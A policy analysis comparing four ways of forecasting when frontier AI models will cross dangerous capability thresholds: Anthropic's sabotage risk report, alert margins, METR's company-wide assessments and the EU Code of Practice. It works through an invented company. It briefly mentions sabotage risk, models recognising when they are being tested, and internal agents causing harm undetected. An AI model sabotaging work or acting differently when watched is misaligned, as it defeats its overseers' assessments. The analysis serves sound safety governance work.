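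The first two premises are good reasons not to withhold a safe model because of what its successors might do, but they aren't reasons to avoid preparing for those successors. The other two are reasons to write forecasts carefully and attach specific duties to them. Developers, evaluators and regulators have tried several ways of doing this.

### A safe model two doublings from the threshold

To compare the designs, consider again the invented company with a 10-hour model, a 40-hour threshold and a doubling time of four months. Suppose it has good evidence that the model is safe and releases a new one every two months. Its next four models will have horizons of about 14, 20, 28 and 40 hours, so the fourth will reach the threshold in eight months. The security programme the company will need by then takes six months, so the company has to start the programme within two months.

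### An assessment that covers later models

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4, as practice for a duty that the company expected to face later. They concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) structured the argument so that it could also apply to later models that stayed within stated limits.

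The limits appear in a table of 13 claims on which the conclusion depends, each with an example of what would cast doubt on it. Examples include a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, and a model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last one the report covered. Some limits concern the company, such as deploying a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing. Every newly trained version, apart from very small patches, also needs at least a partial repeat of the alignment tests, because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour.

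Anthropic then applied the limits to three models. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed within them after a lighter set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet was more capable and both were more likely to recognise when they were being tested. METR agreed that the risk would be low for any model within the limits.

This design carefully covers what carries over from one model to the next, but it doesn't predict when a model will exceed the limits. All three models in the pilot were already public when Anthropic finalised the report in October, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that they put completeness ahead of speed. According to METR (2026), the successor report on Opus 4.6 looked further ahead on one point, claiming that any model trained under Anthropic's current practices in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

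The invented company's horizon would grow from 10 hours to about 17 in three months. The company could release today's model with a full assessment and the 14-hour model with a lighter check. The 20-hour model, due in four months, would need a new assessment. If the company had no earlier reason to think about the threshold, it would have only four months left for a six-month security programme. A new assessment that took as long as the pilot would finish two months after a model had crossed the threshold.

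### A margin below the threshold

A developer can also set the level that triggers a response below the real threshold, so that a model is unlikely to become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, did this and required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and also every three months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates to September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), uses "alert thresholds". An alert means that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one type of cyber capability without reaching the critical level. Google released the model and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert led to preparation without blocking the release, which is the use of forecasts that the arguments for them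 best support.

A margin seems to avoid forecasting, because the developer only has to compare the current model with a fixed number. But choosing that number requires a forecast. If H is the threshold, D the doubling time and L the notice that the developer wants, then:

alert level = H ÷ 2^(L/D)

The invented company tests each new model, so it needs two months' notice to avoid missing the crossing. An alert level of 28 hours would give that notice, but the alert would come in six months and leave only two months for the security programme. To get six months' notice, the company would need an alert level of about 14 hours, which its next model will reach. Today's model would trigger neither alert.

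The margin also gives less warning if progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from four months to two after the company had chosen 14 hours, the alert would give three months' notice instead of six. A developer that uses a margin should therefore recalculate it whenever its estimate of the trend changes.

### Periodic assessment of a whole company

A third approach separates the assessment from releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses four companies, covering the AI agents in use inside them between 16 February and 16 March. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of assessment much more promising for misalignment risks than judging a single model at its public release.

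METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* summarises its October 2026 proposals, which keep the company as the unit of assessment but divide the work into three analyses. The first examines incidents inside the company and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second assesses whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. The third measures how much automation is speeding up capability growth, which is the most direct evidence for a forecast.

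This design deals best with harm before release because it includes internal models. Its weakness is the interval between assessments. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months, they would grow by a factor of 3.6 in the eight months from mid-March to mid-November. A company could be well below a threshold in one assessment and past it in the next.

That would happen to the invented company if assessors visited now and returned in eight months. The first visit would cover the 10-hour model and any stronger model in internal use, which might already have a horizon of 14 hours. The assessors would probably warn, as METR did, that the danger would grow in the coming months. The company could still release today's model, because the design doesn't tie releases to the warning. By the second visit, a model would have reached the threshold. Assessments every three months would give more notice, but only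 if the assessors can finish each one in that time.

### A duty to estimate the date

Of the four designs, only the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a dated forecast. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company to define "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as loss of control. For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Internal models count, because the estimate is of when the company will "have" such a model.

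According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the chapter applies to models that could pose systemic risks, which the EU currently defines as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the Code is optional. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported that the Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that full enforcement was due from 2 August. For companies that sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

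Whether a company may release a model depends on that model's own risks, not on the estimate, which belongs in the company's safety framework. A company could forecast a crossing next month and still release today's model if that model's risks were acceptable. It must still make the forecast before the release, because it has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office receives the whole framework without redactions, but the public may see only a summary, so outsiders may not be able to check how well the company forecasts.

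Another part of the Code loosely links the forecast to preparation. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. If they find a risk that they will not follow their frameworks, they must plan how to fix this. They must also review a framework sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it will become seriously inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities.

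The invented company would have to write an estimate such as "between six and twelve months, most likely eight", give its reasons, and outline the safeguards it would need once a model reached the next tier. It could then release today's model. If it waited for its annual review, the 40-hour model would arrive four months before the review. On the better reading of the Code, the company's own estimate gives it grounds to review the framework now, and it would then find that the security programme must start within two months. But the Code doesn't state that an estimate alone triggers a review, so a company could argue that it may wait.

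### Turning an estimate into a start date

The table compares the four designs for the invented company, which needs to start its security programme by month 2. All of them would let the company release today's model.

| Design | What today's release requires | Next point at which the company must act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment with limits | A full assessment and a list of limits | Month 4, when the 20-hour model exceeds the limits |
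| Alert level of 28 hours | The usual tests | Month 6 |
| Alert level of 14 hours | The usual tests | Month 2 |
| Company assessment every eight months | Nothing, because the assessment is separate from releases | Month 8, when a model reaches the threshold |
| Estimate of the crossing date | A dated estimate with reasons and an outline of later safeguards | Now, or month 12 if the company waits for its annual review |

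Only the lower alert level would reliably make the company start on time. The Code requires all the necessary information but doesn't clearly require the company to act on it. A small addition would fix this by having the company also state how long its safeguards take to build and subtract that time from the estimated crossing date to get a start date. At each release, it would have to show either that the start date had not arrived or that work had begun. Otherwise, it would have to delay the release until work began, even if the model was safe. The forecast would never count against a model whose developer was preparing on time.

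The company should count back from the early end of its range of crossing dates, because it would have an incentive to choose a late date and a central estimate would leave it unprepared about half the time. METR used a high percentile for the same reason when it estimated what OpenAI might build. For the invented company, the early end is six months away and the programme takes six months, so work would have to begin with today's release.
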